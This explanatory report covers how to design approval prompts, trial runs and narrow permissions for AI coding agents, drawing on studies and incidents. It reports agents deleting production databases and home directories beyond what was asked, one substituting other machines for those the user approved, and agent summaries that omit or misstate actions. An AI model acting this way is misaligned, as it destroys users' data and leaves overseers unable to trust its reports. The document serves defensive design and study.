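Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the plain prompt to the ledger, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. The effect of organising the facts is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for the type and length of the task and for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the difference at −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Compared with the log, the ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals or none. Only 20 people used each screen, and 12 decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by 12 people.

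Ledger users also approved fewer legitimate requests than log users, by an adjusted 1.7 points, though the interval runs from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more. Ledger users decided about five seconds faster. Both detailed screens were more tiring than the plain prompt, which scored 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 44.3 for the log and 43.0 for the ledger.

Rearranging the facts seemed to help most in 12-step tasks, where people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 requests on either screen. The researchers suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain. These groups are small and overlap, so the results are weak evidence, useful mainly for deciding what to study next.

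Real requests are also rarely split evenly between safe and unsafe. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people decide as they did in the study. Out of 1,000 requests, a reviewer using the ledger would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 140 legitimate ones, and would spend about nine hours reading. A reviewer who knows that danger is rare would probably decline fewer requests of both kinds. Either way, a screen that takes half a minute to read makes sense only for a small number of actions.

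The volunteers also judged invented office tasks, not changes to servers or databases. An engineer who knows the system might catch more, but the commands are harder to read than an email attachment's name. Yan's experiment with 113 people excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Neither experiment measured how well an operations team would do.

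### Four principles

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles, which also suit the Terraform case:

- Quote the user's limit. The screen repeats the original words, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember them. Grigorev would have seen his own instruction to leave production alone.
- Show the exact action, including the object it would affect. For Grigorev, this means the command together with the state file it would use.
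- State the combined consequence in one place. Directly above the buttons, the ledger explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Grigorev could have read: "The state file now lists the live course platform, and this command deletes everything in that file."
- Link each claim to its evidence, and show any gaps. Grigorev could have opened the step that unpacked the archive, and a preview listing the live database.

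The ledger shows the user's limit and the request's consequence on the same screen for the person to compare, without labeling the request a violation.

### Why the facts should come from a recorder

In Hossain and colleagues' design, a recorder outside the agent's control logs each call the agent makes, with its details and effects, and tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads the raw invoices and a template and then writes report.csv, the recorder lists both as sources, even if the agent used only one. This can cause unnecessary warnings, but it keeps sensitive sources from dropping out of the record.

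An agent that has made a mistake will probably repeat it when it describes its own work. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people use Microsoft's Magentic-UI for tasks such as ordering a pizza. In one run, the on-screen log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

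Agents also leave most of their actions out of their own reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final messages in 5,851 real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Readers most need an accurate account when an agent has departed from its plan, but the further an agent departed, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

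A summary can omit actions without being false, and one that listed every file read would be useless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, but the model they used accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a person checking the same logs accepted 36, so they drew no conclusion about false claims. Their results still show that an approval screen needs a better source than the agent's summary.

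A recorder can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues used theirs to classify each proposed action as allowed, violation or unknown, and blocked the last two. They tested two small models in 120 runs that contained an attack. Unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 58 to 7 with Qwen3-8B. With each model, four fewer of the 120 legitimate runs finished. Without the user's own limit, the monitor detected only 37.5% of cumulative violations, down from 86.2%, and raised false alarms on 12.5% of legitimate requests.

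The recorder's accuracy depends on how much of the system it can see. When the researchers hid some events, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown action cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. On a live system, another company can hold some of the missing facts. At PocketOS, Cursor could have recorded the deletion request, but only Railway's records showed that the volume belonged to production. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of exactly what is missing.

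### The fields of a blast-radius statement

According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a security warning identifies a risk, lets people choose to avoid it, and explains what happens if the risk becomes real. A blast-radius statement does the same for one action. The ledger's principles and the earlier incidents suggest seven fields for this statement.

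| Field | What the reader needs | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Target and environment | Full name, identifier, and production or staging | The volume identifier at PocketOS gave no hint of production |
| Number of objects | A count, with names if the list is short | Grigorev expected a few duplicates, not a whole platform |
| Dependants | The services, jobs and people using the object now | Students were finishing a course on Grigorev's platform |
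| What is lost | The data, any backups that go with it, and the age of the newest separate copy | AWS's automated backups disappeared with the database |
| Undo | The method, who can use it, and the deadline | Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible |
| Unknowns | Relevant facts that nobody has checked | The PocketOS agent had not checked the volume's environment |
| Narrower alternative | A smaller or reversible step towards the same goal | Grigorev could have left the duplicates running overnight |

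Evidence for the first field comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses also treat the wrong patient when two are easily confused. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as the patient due for surgery. So neither a name alone nor an identifier that nobody recognises is enough.

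A visible cue can help without adding another prompt. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Doctors and other staff placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed a photograph. The study was observational, so other differences may have contributed. For a server, the nearest equivalent is a large "PRODUCTION" label next to a volume's name, but the study doesn't show how well that would work.

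Developers want the undo field too. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that permission systems make reversibility clearer. The undo field should include a deadline, because the saved copy may expire before someone reads that the change is "recoverable".

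### The PocketOS deletion, written out

If Cursor showed Crane a permission prompt, it might have looked like this:

> "Allow this command? `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-…")`"

The following statement is constructed from facts that became public after the deletion:

> "This deletes one volume, 3d2c42fb-…, which holds the PRODUCTION database. You asked for a task in staging and did not request a deletion. Car rental businesses use this database for their bookings. The backups on the volume would also be deleted, and your newest separate backup is three months old. Deletion through the API is immediate, and you cannot undo it. The dashboard would give you 48 hours to restore the volume. I don't know whether Railway keeps another copy or whether this volume has anything to do with the credential error. I could instead leave the volume in place and correct the staging credential."

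The statement takes about half a minute to read, and the first two sentences would probably have been enough to make Crane decline.

No single system had all of these facts. The conversation contained Crane's request, and Railway could have supplied the volume's environment. According to Railway's API documentation, which an employee quoted in *Postgress volume lost*, the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". PocketOS had to supply the age of the separate backup. Software could have found that a service was using the volume, but it could have found that customers would arrive to collect cars on Saturday morning only if somebody had written this in the service's description. A team can prepare by labelling important databases with an owner and a purpose.

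Suppose the agent had written the statement itself. If its later confession was accurate, it believed the deletion would affect only staging, and might have written, "This removes a staging volume to fix a credential mismatch. Production is unaffected." Crane would have had more reason to approve this than the bare command, so a statement based on the agent's guess can be worse than no statement.

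The undo field also has to reflect changes at the provider. After the change announced in Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the third paragraph would instead list a 48-hour window to restore the volume through either route. A warning of immediate loss would then be wrong, and a few exaggerated warnings would lead people to discount the rest.

### Prompts that people stop seeing

Even a good statement loses its effect if people see it too often. Psychologists call the decline in response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*, and approval fatigue is partly an example of it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer than earlier studies had, tracking their brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a second experiment, people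 installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less over three weeks.

Varying a warning's symbol, background colour and animation slowed the decline in both experiments. For production approvals, though, a layout that keeps changing could make the target harder to find. It seems better to keep the fields in the same order and make the whole screen look unlike an ordinary permission prompt. The review of privacy notices and security warnings reports that people who learn to ignore warnings in one system may carry the habit to a similar one, so they may also ignore a deletion screen that resembles forty harmless prompts.

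Showing the screen less often is probably more effective than redesigning it. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which people who saw a message more frequently were only a third as likely to notice at once that it had changed. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 5,851 sessions, agents took an average of 61 actions each. Only 1,148 actions in the whole collection matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletion. A full statement for those alone would have appeared about once in five sessions. (The patterns would miss some dangerous commands, including a deletion through a provider's API.)

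### Typing a name

Typed confirmation forces a pause and can also direct attention to the fact that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked online workers to review games, one of which appeared to need a browser plugin. For some workers, the plugin's publisher was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. Several versions of the installation window made people engage with the publisher's name before they could continue, for example by retyping it, moving the mouse across it or watching its letters appear. The researchers' preferred versions reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

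In another experiment, the researchers showed people the same window many times with nothing useful in the highlighted field, then put essential information there. People whose window forced a pause were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with an ordinary window.

What the person types therefore matters. AWS's console asks for "delete me", which confirms that the person intends to delete something but doesn't draw attention to which database. Crane would have learned nothing from retyping "3d2c42fb" either, but typing "pocketos-production" would have made him read the fact he was missing. The researchers disabled pasting so that people had to read the name, and they expected retyping to be annoying enough to suit only actions with severe consequences.

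A typed confirmation doesn't prove that a person approved the action, because an agent that controls the browser could fill in the box itself. Hospitals have a similar problem with the barcodes on patients' wristbands. Weatherford and colleagues report that staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bed, which passes the computer's check without confirming who is in the bed.

### A second approver

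A second reviewer can catch a mistake that the first one missed, but requiring both to approve also means refusing more legitimate requests. If two reviewers judged every request independently, each with the ledger's error rates, and both had to approve, they would let through 0.242 × 0.242, or about 6%, of unsafe requests, down from 24%. They would also approve only 0.858 × 0.858, or about 74%, of legitimate requests, down from 86%.

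The real benefit would be smaller because the reviewers' mistakes are not independent. If a statement wrongly places a volume in staging, it will mislead both reviewers. The second reviewer is more useful if they know something the first doesn't, such as which monthly job reads a table. In the invented `customers_old` example, the second reviewer should come from the finance team, whose approval the deletion needs anyway.

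Designers must also decide who sees the warning. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes two arrangements on a ward for newborns. In one, doctors entered medication orders and nurses countersigned them; in the other, nurses entered the orders and doctors countersigned. The computer showed its warnings at the doctor's step in both arrangements. Similarly, a developer can request a deletion, but the blast-radius statement should reach whoever can judge the deletion's consequences.

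People may also try to get around extra controls. Weatherford and colleagues report that limiting doctors to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Some staff avoided the limit by using a colleague's login. Engineers might also share accounts if their team requires a second approver for every routine change.

### A dependency check that blocks deletion

Some deletions should not go ahead even if a person approves them. Salesforce's *SafetyAndGuardrails*, sample code for business agents, shows how to enforce this. The agent collects a record's identifier and asks the user to confirm the deletion. It then counts the records that depend on that one, and the delete function becomes available only if there are none. In the sample conversation, the agent finds three dependent records, blocks the deletion and sends the user to an administrator.

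The count is an enforced limit, so the user's "confirmed" can't override it. But the user has to confirm before the agent counts the dependent records, and the confirmation request contains only an 18-character identifier. The agent also reports how many dependent records there are without naming them, so the user doesn't learn whether they are live orders or old test entries. It would be better for the agent to count first, show the customer's name and the dependent records, and then ask for confirmation if the deletion is still possible.

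A count of zero means only that the check found nothing. A check that looks only for linked records will miss a finance job that reads the table once a month. The statement should therefore specify what the check covered, for example "No linked records. Scheduled jobs not checked." Finding such effects before a command runs is a separate technical problem.

### Tying approval to the exact action

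Salesforce's sample accepts "yes" or "proceed" as confirmation and stores it as a true-or-false value, separate from the record's identifier. The published snippets don't show a step that clears this value when the identifier changes. Unless a developer adds one, a "yes" for one customer's record could carry over to another's.

Hossain and colleagues, like Hua and colleagues, attach each approval to the details the person reviewed. The ledger also checks again if those details change. For a deletion, the details should include the objects to be deleted as well as the text of the command. Suppose a user approves a command to delete every branch whose name starts with "old-", and nine branches match. Before the command runs, a colleague creates "old-invoices-fix". The same command would now delete ten branches. If the harness stored the nine names, it could delete only those or ask again.

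A provider can support this by separating the preparation of a change from its execution. Abdelwahab describes how Railway collects proposed changes to a project and shows the user the differences. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual changes first. A user can therefore accept a new setting and reject a database removal proposed alongside it.

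The person's refusal should be just as specific. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Crane had clicked "no" on the volume deletion, the agent might have tried to empty the database instead. A button labelled "No, don't delete anything for this task" would have given the harness a limit to enforce.

### When the statement misleads

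A clear statement can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the original screen, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

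*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap among 36 people overseeing an agent. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a statement works.

Length is another risk. An agent could list every service connected to a database, every possible failure and every fact it hadn't checked, with the word "production" easy to miss in the middle. The target, the environment and the worst consequence should come first, with the supporting evidence one click away. The unknowns field should include only facts that could change the decision, because people will stop reading it if it always contains "there may be other dependencies".

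Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may trust a confident but incorrect summary, and call for a study that deliberately shows them wrong or incomplete summaries. A team could run a small version with harmless data by labeling a test copy of the production database "staging" in the statement, leaving the correct environment in the linked evidence, and counting how many reviewers open the link before they approve.

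## Finding out what a command will do: Caper and trial runs

A blast-radius statement can only include what somebody knew about the command beforehand, and reading the command may not reveal what it will do. Many software projects use a tool called Make, which takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, the Makefile. By convention, "make clean" deletes the files that the last build produced. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which a user asks for those files to be deleted and the agent proposes "make clean". Because the Makefiles differ, the command deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and the version history in the other. An approver that sees only the request and the command can't tell which will happen.

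The researchers built Caper, an automated approver that runs each command in isolation first and then decides whether to keep the result.

### A home directory deleted by mistake

A command's effect can also depend on a *variable*, a name that the shell replaces with a stored value. For example, `$HOME` normally stands for the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents and settings.

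On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* says he was using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the day before, in a high-autonomy mode of Codex. During a clean-up, a subagent assigned to review work expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. That command deletes a folder and its contents without moving them to the Trash, and Shumer stopped it too late to save most of his files.

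OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (an isolated area for running commands) and no automated review. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

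For example, an agent could set `$HOME` to `/tmp/review-7` for a single test and then clean up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`. That same command deletes `/tmp/review-7` if the new value is still in effect, but deletes the user's own files if the value applied only to the test.

The reported command in Shumer's case spelled out the path, so a careful reader could have recognised the danger. So did a command that Willison (2025) quotes from an earlier Claude Code incident, which listed three project folders and then `~/`, the shorthand for the home directory. The danger was harder to see in a case covered by Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude Opus 4.8 was testing whether a script would refuse to delete the developer's home directory. The script correctly identified the directory as dangerous, but the test's clean-up step reused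 the same variable and deleted the directory.

A sandbox without access to Shumer's home directory would have protected his files regardless of the command. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying a report by The Decoder, Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. Such a check addresses `rm -rf "$HOME"` but could miss a deletion inside a Makefile.

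### How Caper decides

Caper works inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files. In one recorded run, an agent wanted to run `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine check of the software a project depends on. Caper handles a command like this in six steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off. A tracing program records each time the command opens a file, starts another program or tries to connect to something. Caper holds back the output, so the agent learns nothing yet.
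3. It extracts the events that matter: lasting changes to files, connection attempts, output, and reads of password files or other protected data. For a small text file, it includes the lines that changed. For output and connections, it lists what the same process had read earlier, because that data may be leaking.
4. It condenses these events into an *effects report* of at most 8 kilobytes. The report says what it leaves out and whether the command finished.
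5. A separate model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command. Its instructions tell it not to obey any text in the files or output, and not to treat an absence of observed harm as proof of safety.
6. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way.

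The script in this example read `.env`, a file that holds credentials, and tried to contact three outside addresses. The raw record was 165 kilobytes, and the report was 3.4 kilobytes. The model blocked the command because it went beyond a dependency check.

The agent can use the reason for a block to finish the job. In another run, the user asked for a deployment with a compiled program, whose instructions nobody could read as text. The program also replaced a source file with the comment "// removed". After Caper blocked it and gave the reason, the agent copied the project's files to the staging folder itself. Agents under Claude Code's auto mode usually receive only the fixed denial text.

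Running the command and restoring the container adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The model's decision typically takes another 3.2 seconds.

### Dangerous tasks and their harmless twins

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. One was SABER, from which they used 682 development tasks. Each can go wrong in a particular way, such as by deleting data or leaking a password. Some tasks contain planted instructions, some give the agent an opportunity to make a mistake, and in others the user asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous.

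The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, hides the harm inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. The researchers built it from 13 projects in an earlier test. They packaged each tool as a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tools does its job and also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention.

Each dangerous task has a *twin* with the same request, files and command, but a harmless tool. An approver that blocks everything unfamiliar would do well on the dangerous tasks but badly on the twins, where blocking the tool is always a mistake.

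All the systems in this table used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent.

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
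| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS (staging) | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Caper had the lowest rate of harm on both benchmarks and blocked one of the 102 twins. Frequent blocking did not by itself prevent harm. TS-Guard, a model that scores the risk of each action, blocked at least one command in 87% of YoloFS-Ext tasks but blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks.

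YoloFS-Ext suits Caper particularly well, because Caper's designers built the benchmark and the harm is always a change to a local file, which Caper records. Other researchers built SABER, although Wu and colleagues revised its scoring to remove false alarms. Under the original scoring, Caper still did best, with harm in 9.0% of tasks compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

The researchers also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as auto mode's approver, so the comparison doesn't test auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They then put Caper into Claude Code in place of auto mode's approver, with the same models. On SABER, harm dropped from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm dropped from 62.7% to 6.9%.

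The SABER results are less impressive for destructive actions. On the tasks about destroying data, harm occurred in 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. The rate was 18.2% with Caper inside Claude Code. These groups are too small to rank the two systems. Observing the effect of a command such as "drop this table" may add little because the effect is already clear from the command, and the approver still has to decide whether the user wanted it.

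Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that agents completed safely from 57.4% without any approval to 48.6%, and raised the share in which they declined or paused for the user from 9.1% to 19.1%. The low rate of blocked twins understates how often Caper interrupts agents, because it counts only the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked something in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so at least five twins had some command blocked.

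### Predicting effects and observing them

The researchers tested whether a model could work out a command's effects by reading the code, which would make it unnecessary to run every command in a container. They had the same model inspect the command and the files it refers to, then predict what would happen. The approver received this prediction instead of the effects report.

| What the approver received | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
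|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions and observations both reduced harm, but only observations also reduced false blocks of the harmless twins. Predictions allowed slightly less harm, in four tasks instead of eight. But with predictions the approver blocked three of every five harmless tools, and a developer would soon switch off an approver that did that. The model couldn't read compiled programs, and with predictions the approver blocked every twin that used one.

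Removing the changed lines from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because the approver missed more overwritten files. Without those lines, the list of changes still shows that a file was deleted, but an overwritten file appears only as a file with a different size.

Observed effects didn't help every model in the same way. With a weaker approver, they reduced the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Without a report of the effects, that model may have been preventing harm mainly by blocking commands whose effects it couldn't determine. With one, it allowed more commands and sometimes missed the harmful entry.

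In another variation, the approver saw only the command and the effects report, not the request or the conversation. Harm fell to 1.0% and no twins were blocked. That is better than the full version of Caper, but the result depends on the benchmark, where the damaged file is never one the user asked to change. In ordinary work, one user may want a file deleted and another may not, so the approver needs to see the request.

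### Staging the changes, or undoing them later

YoloFS, after which YoloFS-Ext is named, also lets commands run before anyone judges them. The agent works on a staging file system, which keeps its changes separate from the user's real files. After each command, the agent sees a summary of what changed and can revert it. At the end, a person reviews all the changes and decides whether to commit them.

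In the experiment, agents using YoloFS reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those runs ended in harm. Of the 36 runs without a revert, 33 ended in harm. The agent could see the damage in all of them, but often took no action. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should judge the changes before they become permanent.

That comparison leaves out the person who would review the changes. The researchers scored the files as the agent would have handed them over, so a careful reviewer might have rejected some of the damage. This review covers the whole result at once, but it may involve hundreds of changed files. Rejecting an early mistake can also mean redoing later work that relied on it, whereas Caper rolls back the single command that caused the problem.

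An older design, GoEx (2024), lets an action run, has a person check the result, and relies on being able to undo the action. It also limits the damage the action can do in the meantime. This suits actions that can be reliably reversed, such as adding a label to an email. An agent can't unsend a password, though, and it can restore a deleted record only if a copy exists. Railway, for example, now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours.

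### Effects that leave the container

Caper can restore only the files in its container. If a command deletes a cloud volume or drops a table in a database on another server, restoring the container doesn't bring it back. Caper therefore switches the network off during the trial, which prevents such damage but also hides much of what the command would have done.

One of the July 2026 complaints about GPT-5.6 is a case of this kind. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos posted a screenshot in which the model said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" that cleared the tables of his live database. Such tests often empty a database so that each run starts from the same state. In Caper's container, they would have failed to connect to the database. The report would have listed the address they tried to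 reach, which might have been enough for an approver to object, but nothing about the tables.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a *recording proxy*, a program that receives each request in place of the real service, records it and returns a placeholder answer. With a proxy, the deletion request at PocketOS would have appeared in the report without reaching Railway. The approver could have compared "volumeDelete" with a request for routine work in staging, but the proxy wouldn't have shown that the volume held the production database.

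Placeholder answers can also change what a program does. Suppose a clean-up script requests a list of old volumes from the provider and then deletes each one. If the proxy returns an empty list, the script deletes nothing and the trial looks harmless, but on the live system the same script might delete forty volumes. A proxy could avoid this by passing on read-only requests and holding back writes, but somebody would have to classify the requests for each provider. Later steps would also go wrong if they depended on a write that the proxy held back.

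Even a complete trial shows only what happened in one run. A program can behave differently at another time or in another environment, and a malicious one can detect the container and hold back its harmful actions during the trial. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

### Trying out a change to a live database

Databases have their own ways to test a change before it becomes permanent. Suppose the invented online shop has about 40 test customers, all with addresses ending in "@example.com", and the developer asks an assistant to delete them. The assistant writes a condition that matches any address containing "example". (All the numbers are illustrative.)

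The simplest test is a *count query*, which uses the same condition but counts the matching rows instead of deleting them. It returns 52. The assistant then lists the 52 addresses and finds that 12 belong to staff at a real customer, example-bakery.com. An account with read-only access can run both queries, so this test can't damage anything.

Listing the targets would also have helped in a case that Ticong describes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. A user had approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, picked three others without asking, and force-deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work. A harness that compared the names in the approval with those in the command could have stopped this without a trial run.

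A count query doesn't reveal what else disappears along with the matching rows. Many databases can automatically delete a customer's orders when somebody deletes the customer. A transaction can expose this, because the harness can look at the result and then cancel everything:

1. The harness opens a transaction and counts the rows in both tables. There are 20,000 customers and 85,000 orders.
2. It runs the deletion, which removes the 52 customers.
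3. It counts again and finds 19,948 customers and 84,610 orders, so 390 orders would disappear too.
4. It rolls the transaction back. All the customers and orders are still there.

The deletion command itself would normally have reported only the 52 customers.

An open transaction can make other programs wait for the rows it has changed, so the harness should roll back before it asks a person for approval. A rollback can't undo every command. PostgreSQL can roll back the removal of a table, for example, but MySQL makes that change permanent immediately, even inside a transaction. A rollback also can't recall an email or reverse a payment that the change triggered in another system. A script that opens its own connection to the database, as Lemos's tests may have done, runs outside the harness's transaction.

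For such a script, the team can restore a recent backup as a separate database and run the script there. Grigorev's nightly job already creates a suitable copy. The trial shows which tables and rows the script changes and how long it takes. It costs money and uses storage, though, and the copy may be a day out of date.

The script must have access only to the copy. The Supabase customer lost 22 tables because the agent supplied the production address where Prisma expected a disposable database. The safest arrangement is to give the script a password that works only on the copy, and to block all other network connections so that it can't email real customers.

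One example in Caper's results shows why file sizes are worth comparing after a command runs. An agent ran "make migrate", which also dropped three tables, on a database stored as a single file in the container. The effects report didn't cover tables, but it recorded that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command because of the likely data loss and the lack of a backup. The agent then backed up the file and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

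File size is a weak signal, though. The harmful command had also compacted the database. Without that step, a database of this type often keeps the empty space, so the file might have stayed at 32 kilobytes. A trial on a restored copy should therefore compare the list of tables and the number of rows in each.

Cloud resources such as servers and volumes usually have no equivalent of a transaction. If the provider or tool offers a dry run, as Terraform does, the assistant can use it. Otherwise it can start with a reversible step, such as stopping a server before deleting it. A team can do the same with a table by renaming it and waiting to see whether anything breaks. The wait has to be long enough for infrequent jobs to run. In the earlier example, finance's invoicing job reads `customers_old` once a month, so a week without errors would prove little.

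The system may change between a trial and the real run. For a database, the harness can check that the real command has the approved result before making it permanent. Once the assistant has corrected its search, for example, the developer might approve the deletion of exactly 40 customers and no orders. The harness then runs the deletion in a new transaction, counts the customers and orders deleted, and commits only if both counts match.

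## Granting only the access a task needs: the Kiro outage and the Ajar measurements

Cloud resources are hard to test in a trial run, so a team also needs to limit the damage an agent can do if nobody catches its mistake. According to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had enough access in December 2025 to delete a system that customers were using.

### Two accounts of the outage

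The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

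In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes another response in which Amazon said more narrowly that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

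The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro chose the deletion, and it told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So the agent may have made a bad choice that limits on the engineer's access should have blocked.

Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A person with the same role could have run the same deletion, but engineers rarely delete a whole live environment to change part of it, so an overly broad role can go unnoticed for years. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

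The dispute resumed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, as cited by Fortune, the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have".

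Without Amazon's internal postmortem, outsiders can't tell what the engineers asked Kiro to do or whether it showed them a permission prompt. Amazon says that Kiro by default asks before acting, but doesn't say whether that default was on.

### How an agent inherits an engineer's access

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Any coding agent can end up with an engineer's access in this way:

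1. The engineer logs in to the cloud provider, which issues a credential for their role. The login tool stores it on their computer.
2. The engineer starts the agent in a terminal. The harness runs commands under the engineer's account, so those commands can use the credential.
3. The agent runs a deletion command, and the provider's command-line tool signs the request with that credential.
4. The provider checks whether the role may delete the resource. It can't tell whether a person or a model chose the command, so it gives both the same answer.

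The provider's log then shows the engineer's name, which makes it harder to find out later what the agent did.

An engineer's role is often broad because it has to cover emergencies as well as daily work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that agents reach resources through access controls designed for people and services. People have other restraints. They usually know which systems their team owns, and AWS would normally have required a second person to approve changes like these, but according to the Financial Times, the engineers in both incidents didn't need that approval.

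AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. But if the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, the request would have failed no matter who approved it.

### Settings that narrow an agent's access

A team can apply least privilege to an agent with five main settings:

- Read-only by default: the agent can list and inspect resources, but needs further permission to change anything.
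- A separate identity: the agent logs in under its own account, so the team can restrict it without restricting the engineer and can find its actions in the log.
- Limited credentials: each credential covers one environment, certain resources and certain actions. The Railway token at PocketOS had none of these limits.
- Short-lived elevation: the agent gets permission to delete for a few minutes, for one task, and then loses it.
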